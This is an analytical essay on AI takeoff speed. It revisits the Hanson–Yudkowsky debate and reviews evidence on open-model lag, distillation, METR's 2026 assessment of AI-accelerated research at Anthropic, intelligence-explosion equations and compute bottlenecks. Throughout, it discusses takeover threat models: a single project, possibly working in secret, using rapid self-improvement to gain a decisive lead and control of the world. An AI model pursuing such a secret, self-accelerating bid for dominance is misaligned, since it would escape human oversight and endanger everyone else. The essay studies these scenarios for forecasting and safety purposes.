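A leader is also limited by its need to trade for things that other people make. Yudkowsky thought advanced nanotechnology might remove this limit. In "Total Nano Domination" he considered a factory that builds things atom by atom, including more factories. Because atoms of one kind are identical, the factory would be surrounded by what he called an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts. If it could make solar cells, it could also power itself.

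Yudkowsky didn't think nanotechnology alone would give control of the world to whoever developed it first. One estimate he cited had some kinds of self-copying machine spreading across the Earth in two days, but even someone with a week's lead would still have to design weapons or some other means of control. Self-copying also comes by degrees. A machine might make 50% of its own parts, then 90%, then all but one expensive chip, and by the time one country had the complete version, others would have versions nearly as good. He was therefore willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually, with no one ever far ahead.

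He worried more about what would follow if fast minds arrived in a world that already had such factories. If the first working brain emulations run at 10,000 times human speed, they can do more than a year of research in an hour, and even a team one day behind might never catch up. He argued that races become less stable as competitors produce more of what they need themselves. He thought the Soviet Union couldn't have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because nobody there could have made another one. A nanofactory with a library of designs would be different because it could make another nanofactory.

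Hanson replied the same day with extracts from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". He thought futurists expected far too much of autarky, or self-sufficiency, because people evolved in small tribes that made everything they needed. Some futurists imagined space colonies that import almost nothing, although a self-sufficient town in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants one. He accepted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but small groups that traded were too, and remained far ahead.

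In the comments, both men expected factories to become more automated step by step. Hanson added that a highly automated factory needn't make everything on the spot, since each group could automate one part of production and ship its products to the others. Yudkowsky objected that most computers do nearly all their work on their own chips, even though sending data to a distant specialised processor costs almost nothing. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing were each probably well adapted to present conditions, and he doubted that anyone knew which way future conditions would push them.

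Hanson has been right about AI hardware so far. No AI company makes its own chips from raw materials, and nearly all of them depend on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that buys its most advanced printing machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Either supplier could slow down a leader that tried to work without others. But Yudkowsky's point about supply chains applies to software. A company can use a better training method the same day on chips it already owns, whereas a better battery needs a new factory first. An AI company therefore depends on outsiders much more for its growth in hardware than for its growth in methods.

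### Could a project hide for long enough?

Yudkowsky said in December 2008 that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years rather than a week. Hanson pointed out that if other people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult "but is hardly unheard-of".

The wartime project to build the atomic bomb is the obvious precedent, and it supports both sides. The United States hid an enormous programme from the public and from Germany and Japan for about three years. But spies inside it leaked secrets to the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most, which tested a very similar bomb in 1949.

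Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether talk of secrecy was dangerous. Hanson argued in "Total Tech Wars" that people can treat any new technology as a total war, in which each side shares nothing and races to be first. If enough people believe this, they will make it true. He preferred rival projects to exchange information or buy shares in one another, so that losing would bother the losers less. Yudkowsky objected to the word "war". He said that he planned to write a computer program, and that he cooperated with the world every time he went to the supermarket. Hanson replied that other people would still see a plan to build an AI that takes over the world as an attack on them.

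Yudkowsky thought the answer depended on how steeply a technology improves. If progress is smooth, nobody dominates even if everyone keeps secrets. If it is somewhat steep, one competitor pulls ahead only if competitors hide their work from each other. If it comes in sudden jumps, somebody will make one more discovery and have the option of taking over, even after years of honest sharing. Hanson's warning about self-fulfilling beliefs applies only to the second case. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology in that case and AI in the third.

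Hanson's remedy is partly in place. Google, which develops its own Gemini models, also owns part of Anthropic, so it has a reason to mind less if Anthropic wins. The two companies still keep their best methods from each other.

### What has leaked so far?

Hanson's prediction about design in "Shared AI Wins" came true to a degree neither man expected. The AI projects of 2008 had almost nothing in common, while nearly every leading language model since 2018 has been a version of the transformer, which Google published in 2017. A researcher who changes companies already understands most of the new employer's system.

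Many researchers have left one AI company to join or start another. All eight people who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023, most of them to start companies. Many AI companies are in California, where the law voids nearly all agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. A company can still sue over stolen files, but former employees will still remember which experiments failed.

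Yudkowsky was right that two networks can't simply swap their contents. Even two transformers of the same size store knowledge in different places if they are trained from different random starting points, so nobody can copy a skill from one to the other like a file. But language models turned out not to need such copying, because they all read and write text, which serves as the common language that he thought AIs would have to build concept by concept.

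In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train smaller models that other companies had designed. One of these, a Qwen model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had instead trained through a long course of reinforcement learning solved only 47%.

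This is close to the trade in learned content that Yudkowsky had ruled out for AIs of different designs, and it doesn't require the consent of the stronger model's owner. Any company that sells access to a model also sells its answers, and it can limit what others learn from them only by watching for suspicious customers or hiding part of what the model writes. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering. It showed users summaries instead of the full reasoning and didn't publish the training method. About four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its training method.

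Rivals have sometimes reached a result at almost the same time. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. The date of the contest explains the timing of the announcements, but not why two companies that had kept their methods to themselves got the same score.

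### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

The lag between open-weight and closed models is the clearest measure of how long a lead lasts, because anyone can run, study and build on open-weight models. They are also the closest equivalent to the package of learned content that no programmer could get in 2008. In October 2025, Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests to estimate that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the index.

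The index also shows how close the leading companies were to one another in the spring of 2026:

| Model | Developer | Released | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | closed | 158.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 19 February 2026 | closed | 156.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 16 April 2026 | closed | 156.2 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April 2026 | closed | 155.1 |
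| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 20 April 2026 | open | 151.6 |

The four closed models score within about three points of each other, which is less than the uncertainty in any one of their scores. Kimi K2.6 scores lower, between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5).

Followers also seem to need less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained the previous version, Kimi K2.5, with about an eleventh of the operations OpenAI used for GPT-5, although it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it.

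The lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

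Results for particular skills mostly fall between those figures. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI safety institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for the same skill and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

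A model can also match an old leader while the current leader moves further ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) calculates that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Still, the open models have become good enough to matter commercially. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. But they think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, from the summer of 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that had raised Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year.

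These lags seriously weaken the idea that one team could keep its gains to itself for years, but they weaken Yudkowsky's scenario, as he described it, much less. A lead of four to ten months has been modest because models have taken months to improve substantially. If one project's AI went from below human level to far above it in a few weeks, a rival six months behind would be far too late. Hanson's argument requires secrets to leak faster than a takeoff happens, and the record shows only that they leak within months.

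### What do the leaders still keep?

The published lags start from the day a company releases a model, but the company has the model earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for about seven months it had a model far better than anything the public could use. In 2026 the leading companies again have stronger models than the ones they sell. Distillation is the most direct leak, and outsiders can't distil a model until its owner releases it. If a company held a model back for seven months and open models took another seven to match it, its head start over the public would be more than a year.

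Its head start over its closest rivals may be much shorter, since they have unreleased models too. Outsiders can't compare models they haven't seen, and a company that was pulling ahead would have good reasons not to say so.

The companies also publish less than they used to. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the size of the network and described the training text. Its report on GPT-4 three years later left out the size, the data, the hardware and the training method, citing competition and safety. The most detailed accounts of how to train a strong model have since come largely from companies that are behind, such as DeepSeek. A follower gains users and reputation by publishing and has less to lose. Those reasons would weaken if it caught up, so the supply of open methods may depend on some companies being behind.

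A team can keep some advantages even after its methods spread. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert is surprised that closed models haven't pulled further ahead of open ones, given how much more computing power their makers have. But he also describes an area that closed companies could dominate, perhaps by training their models directly on users' feedback. A company with hundreds of millions of users sees every day where its model fails, and someone who only downloads a rival model doesn't get that information. This is the cumulative advantage on Hanson's list, and the best current reason to think that the leaders' position could last.

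Only about four companies offer closed models that compete at the top, because hardly anyone else can pay for the training and experiments. By Hanson's reasoning, a small field makes a large gap between first and second place more likely, but the scores from spring 2026 show no such gap. The leading companies have moved forward together and stayed months ahead of everyone else. This is far from both UberTool and the broad economy of traders that Hanson described.

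### Does progress come in lumps?

Rivals can stay level only if none of them makes a very large advance alone. In September 2021 Yudkowsky argued about this with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped develop methods for training models from human feedback. Christiano expected progress to be continuous. Before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, he reasoned, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to attract heavy investment and many competitors. He expected those competitors to find the easy improvements quickly, leaving no large one for a single team to find.

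He had proposed in 2018 that a takeoff be called slow if the world economy doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The name is misleading, because AI has large effects sooner in a slow takeoff than in a sudden one. Someone who expects a sudden jump can believe that life will stay fairly normal until just before it.

Christiano accepted that jumps happen, but mostly in areas that few people have worked on. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated how big a jump AlphaGo had been, and that Go programs had been easy to improve because hardly anyone had invested in them before DeepMind did. If so, AlphaGo is a poor guide to a field that is spending hundreds of billions of dollars. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky replied that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know which quantity to graph, even if it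 didn't look gradual at the time.

Language models have given each of them some support. Their prediction error fell along a smooth curve, as Christiano would expect, but nobody could tell from the curve when a model would be able to prove theorems, as Yudkowsky would expect. Both also gave odds that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. It happened, which is a small point in Yudkowsky's favour because he had given it about twice the probability or more. But two companies did it within days of each other, so neither company gained a lead from it.

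The disagreement affects how people should prepare. If one project jumps ahead, a few people will control the process, and they need to have solved the technical problems beforehand. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that the ability to influence governments and companies as the new systems arrive matters more in a slower takeoff. Hanson argued at the start of *Foom Update* that people have usually worked out how to control things only once they had examples in front of them, and that nobody in the year 1000 could have planned usefully for cars or international courts. Waiting for examples works for AI only if the dangerous systems come after similar, weaker ones.

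Hanson called the issue "lumpiness" and returned to it in several later posts. In 2019 he compared the fear of a single dominant AI to Marx and Engels's expectation that each industry would end up with one giant firm. He also looked for evidence in citation counts. A few papers get most of the citations in every field, but the pattern is much the same across fields, and he saw no sign that AI research was lumpier than the rest.

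Citations are a rough measure because they reflect how much attention a paper gets rather than how much it improves a machine. They also miss advances that companies keep secret, which matter most here. The transformer was a very large lump, but it didn't give Google control of the field, because Google published it and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3. Google's researchers were free to publish in 2017 partly because nobody knew how valuable the design was. A company that found something as important in 2026 would probably recognise its value much sooner and be far less likely to publish it.

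## Is AI now speeding up its own development, and does computing power hold it back?

A company that keeps its best ideas to itself now also uses its own models to help find them. Yudkowsky based his case on this kind of feedback. In 2008 he expected it either to die out quickly or to explode. He thought a smooth course between the two was unlikely, because returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. For many years nobody could test this, because AI contributed too little to AI research.

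### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from the evaluation group worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment and, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

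METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

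METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered in late 2025. If that guess is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than METR's estimate, which covers well-specified tasks. Nobody has shown that the models' usefulness in messier work has grown at the same rate.

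Outsiders cannot check the central conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

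Even so, the finding is evidence that the feedback has not already faded away. It is much weaker evidence for an explosion, because a process that doubles its pace in a year could keep speeding up or settle at the new rate.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which either an observed or an expected speed-up can cross. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading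 indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The statement is therefore largely a forecast, which shows that the company takes the feedback loop seriously but adds little to METR's measurements.

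### How much does AI help a researcher?

A company could speed up for many reasons, so a controlled experiment isolates the effect of AI better. In one that METR ran between February and June 2025, experienced open-source programmers did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. They took about 20% longer with the tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why METR could not trust the results of a larger trial it began that August. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who would have gained most from AI were probably among them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

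METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of refusals by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a large gain for a few months of model progress. But it comes from a pilot with a single task, whose result a computer can measure, and it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

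Surveys give larger but less reliable estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite one in which technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4-fold to twofold, and another in which Anthropic's researchers estimated theirs at about fourfold. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

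Tests that models take without human help also have problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Benchmarks usually remove two difficulties of real research that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out: its goals are ambiguous, and it can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm is better.

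Some sceptics go further. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, November 2025) argues that sixty years of effort have produced no case of the process Good described. According to the paper, no program has improved itself for long without people, human researchers have produced every important new design, and performance has followed smooth scaling laws. El Louadi also sees diminishing returns, since by his figures annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2021 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

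A year later, METR found both an acceleration and a large contribution from AI, which answers part of this. El Louadi's evidence for smooth progress was also weaker than it looked. He calculated his curve from the growth of computing power and a published scaling law, so it would have been smooth even if better methods had made real progress speed up. Gains on an exam must also shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100%. But he was right that no AI improves itself without people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

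### How does today's loop differ from a seed AI?

Yudkowsky's seed AI was a single program that would rewrite itself. In 2026 thousands of people and far more AI agents work on the next model, which is then trained in a data centre. The agents don't rewrite the program they run on. Most of a model's ability is in its trained parameters, which nobody, including the model, can read and edit like ordinary code.

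*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into stages, which include thinking of ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments, preparing data, monitoring training runs and analysing the results. AI can help at every stage, but not equally well. In one early experiment, models predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. There is much less evidence that AI helps monitor and repair training runs.

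The companies' own figures suggest the amount of AI work has grown very quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures measure activity, and a team can write eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also tracks the number of experiments and the resulting models' abilities, and reports that the agents' performance is still uneven.

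AI has already made some discoveries that speed up AI training. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on a language model, which found improvements that cut the training time of such models by 1%. That gain is tiny, but whether such gains add up to an intelligence explosion depends on how many more each one makes possible.

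### When does the loop speed itself up?

Economists studying this question usually start from an equation for research in general:

dA/dt = A^φ · L^λ

A is the efficiency of AI methods, so doubling A halves the computation needed for a given result. L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.75, for example, twice as many researchers produce about 1.7 times as much progress (2^0.75). The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last, and a fixed human staff will improve A by a smaller percentage every year.

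Now suppose AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, C. When methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C · A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = C^λ · A^(φ + λ)

Each doubling of A takes less time than the last if φ + λ is greater than 1, and more time if it is less than 1. This is because doubling A multiplies the rate of progress by 2^(φ + λ), but the next doubling requires twice as much progress. The next doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2^(φ + λ) times as long as the last one.

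The table shows two imaginary cases. Both have λ = 0.75 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

| Doubling of A | Months needed if φ = 0.75 (sum 1.5) | Months needed if φ = −0.25 (sum 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 17 |
| 3rd | 6.0 | 24 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 34 |
| 5th | 3.0 | 48 |

With φ = 0.75, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. With φ = −0.25, the first five doublings take more than 11 years. Progress never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so growth slows instead of exploding. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so that alone does not rule out an explosion.

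In the 2008 debate, Shulman's equation for a project staffed by emulations worked much the same way and left the same thing unknown. Whitfill and Wu call the evidence on φ + λ imperfect and mixed, and say the sum could be above 1.

The equation also shows what Yudkowsky meant when he called a smooth course unlikely, since doublings take equal time only if φ + λ is exactly 1. But progress would still look close to steady exponential growth if the sum were slightly above 1. At 1.05, ten doublings would improve the methods a thousandfold, while the doubling time would fall only from 12 months to about 9.

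The model adds more researchers but doesn't make them more intelligent. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the result a "labour explosion" and thinks the model may understate what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### What if thinking needs experiments?

The equation treats research as pure thought, but an AI researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether a new idea works. A million AI researchers who share the same chips can't each run a large experiment, a limit known as the compute bottleneck.

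How much computing power holds back AI research depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. If better thinkers can choose the right experiment, or learn as much from a small one as from a large one, they can skip many others. If every idea needs its own large test, more thinkers just add to the ideas waiting to be tested. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, one input can largely replace the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input sets a limit. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

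Whitfill and Wu combine research compute K and labour L with a standard formula. If both count equally, it is

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose a company keeps the same chips for its experiments but gets a hundred times as much thinking from AI, starting from K = L = 1:

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the thinking | The most that any amount of thinking could give |
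|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

The condition for an explosion is still φ + λ > 1 if σ is above 1, but it becomes φ > 1 if σ is below 1. If φ exceeded 1, even a fixed human staff would eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. The exploding case in the earlier table has φ = 0.75, so a σ below 1 would eventually stop it, though it might not do so soon. At σ = 0.8, research effort can still grow up to 16-fold before the limit binds completely, which could produce a very large burst of progress.

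### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what companies had bought. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. If a company can easily replace people with chips, it should buy many more chips per person when chips become cheaper relative to wages.

Measured per unit of computation, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose. This gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. At that value, chips and researchers can easily replace each other, so limited computing power would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

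But researchers at a leading company may need experiments close in size to its largest models, and those models grew enormously over the decade. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured computing power by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, dividing research compute by the compute used for training. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers do when they cannot do without something. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for things that are useful only together, like left and right shoes.

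The two estimates use the same purchases but point in opposite directions because they count those purchases in different units. There is some reason to prefer the estimate based on experiments. If raw computation were the right unit, adjusting for the size of the training runs should not have changed the result, but it moved the result from one extreme to the other.

The data for that estimate are weaker. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though they wanted to study that number. The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain, because it dropped to 0.89, just below 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently. They urged caution about both results. They also assumed that AI did none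 of the research before 2025, which they considered safe for the years up to 2023 but borderline for 2024.

The explosion Yudkowsky argued for in the 2008 debate is possible if the figure is 2.58, but at −0.10 progress would stall unless companies kept adding chips. So far they have kept adding them. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, which may be why METR, according to Lorica, found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but experiments use a separate share of the chips. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to its growing compute for research and development. If that is right, the company's record is little evidence of what AI researchers could do with a fixed number of chips.

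### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if people, chips and all other outside inputs stopped growing. They followed one improvement around the loop, with rough estimates for each step:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of methods have both been tripling every year, so 1% more effort seems to produce about 1% more efficiency in the long run.
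2. A 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index by about 0.065 points.
3. To complete the loop, that rise in the score must produce at least another 1% of research effort.

Each point on the index must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 0.065, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

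Nobody has measured this directly. They based a rough upper limit on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, a figure they thought was almost certainly too high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had brought no clear gain, and Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, so a fourfold gain works out to 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

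Yudkowsky's number k, which he used to explain why Engelbart's tools never took off, can also describe this loop. If each point brings 9% where 15% is needed, k is about 0.6. The loop then makes an improvement from outside about two and a half times as large as it would otherwise have been, but each further gain is smaller than the last. On these figures, the loop would stall on its own, but combined with growing budgets it would produce fast and fairly smooth progress.

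The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and it has probably been rising. The next point on the index may matter more than the last, because a model that can finish a whole research task is far more useful than one that can only suggest the next line of code. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out that the loop will soon sustain itself. They also leave out the slower economic route, in which better models earn more money, which buys more chips.

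Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use the same amount of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process to a hundredth of the computation, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency almost doubles. Progress then slows until AI learns to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Growth spurts are likely in measurable work, such as making code run faster, and some of that work has a natural limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

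A self-improvement loop could also sustain itself in a narrow range of abilities. Models might keep getting better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without getting equally good at medicine or running a business. That would be an explosion in Yudkowsky's sense, because a machine would be improving its own improver, but it would not yet produce the broad superiority his scenario needed.

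In a 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record of predictions) gave 8%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the superforecasters' figure rose to 18% for a future in which AI outperforms people on month-long research projects. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were already close to threefold, although it measured progress differently from the survey.

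### How short can each turn of the loop get?

Ord thinks the usual equations make an explosion look more abrupt than it could be, because they assume that AI can use each improvement the moment it exists. But researchers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. He calls the time this takes the "generation time".

In the exploding case above, A becomes infinite after 41 months. If the AI researchers instead begin at the same pace but get a new model only every six months, A is about 17 after 42 months and about 410 after five years. That is still enormous growth, but A never becomes infinite. Ord proves that, however much each turn of the loop adds, growth can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the turns shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

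The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985. If AI designs the chips it runs on, and each doubling in speed halves the time needed for the next, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and all of them are over within four years. Ord doubts that any real loop could keep getting faster like this. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. An agent can take just seconds to redesign its scaffold, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and instructions. This loop is the fastest and the most like a seed AI, but Ord expects it to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same, much as Eurisko ran out of useful heuristics.

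*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) makes a similar case about testing. In Luuk's simulations, a more intelligent agent is better at choosing which idea to test, but each test takes the same time for every agent. If one agent makes the best choice 90% of the time, and another does so 10% of the time and otherwise guesses, the first can be at most nine times as fast. Even an agent that always made the best choice needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one.

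Much of this result follows from Luuk's assumption that his agents can't invent quicker tests. He also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work. AI research is digital, but its tests take anywhere from a few minutes to the months of a large training run. The timescale of "weeks or less" that Yudkowsky gave in 2008 is shorter than a single generation of large models, so a takeoff that fast would have to come almost entirely from the later stages of training or from software around the model.

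Ord considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through several phases. In the first, progress is exponential, at the speed of human research. In the second, AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement takes less time, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate, and then levels off near some limit. METR's finding would fit the beginning of the second phase, but it would also fit a modest speed-up that goes no further.

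If Ord is right, the smooth course is less of a coincidence than Yudkowsky thought, because a minimum generation time stops the curve from becoming vertical. Yudkowsky's objection still partly stands, because growth in the third phase is steady only if every turn of the loop produces the same percentage gain, which Ord assumes but can't show.

Smooth progress could also be very fast. If each generation took two months and doubled the efficiency of the methods, efficiency would rise 64-fold in a year, compared with the roughly sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for recent years.

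## Could a small team with little computing power still do it?

Ord's generation times and the estimates of compute bottlenecks describe AI that learns roughly as language models do, and would no longer apply if somebody found a far more efficient way for machines to learn. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies the brain as a guide to future AI, expects this to happen. His *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) is the fullest recent defence of the "brain in a box in a basement". He knew he was in a small minority, since most AI safety researchers thought the scenario extremely unlikely or already refuted.

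### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes points out that people can start companies and build them up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without anyone smarter assigning them tasks. He thinks language models will never be able to do this. Some learning method must make it possible in people, and he thinks most of that method is in the cortex. He describes the cortex as more or less one learning method that starts from random settings and is repeated across some 100 million similar units. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the units work, but the theories contradict each other and the programs based on them are toys. A correct and complete theory would let programmers build a machine that does what the cortex does, so Byrnes concludes that a very powerful learning method is still undiscovered. Like Yudkowsky in 2011, he argues that the genome is too small for this method to be very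 complicated.

The brain proves that such a method exists, but not that researchers have missed it. One reader replied that researchers may already have found the cortex's main trick. Several network designs quite unlike the transformer perform about as well as it does but no better, which suggests that the same thing limits them all and that most gains come from scale. Another reader answered that this limit could come from the approach all these designs share.

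Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a brain-like AI from scratch to human level. That might take many months, so he expects researchers to use something like ten H100 chips for a couple of weeks. Running at 40% of their top speed, ten H100s perform about 5 × 10²¹ operations in two weeks, roughly 1/4,000 of the number used to train GPT-4. At $2 an hour per chip, the two weeks would cost less than $7,000.

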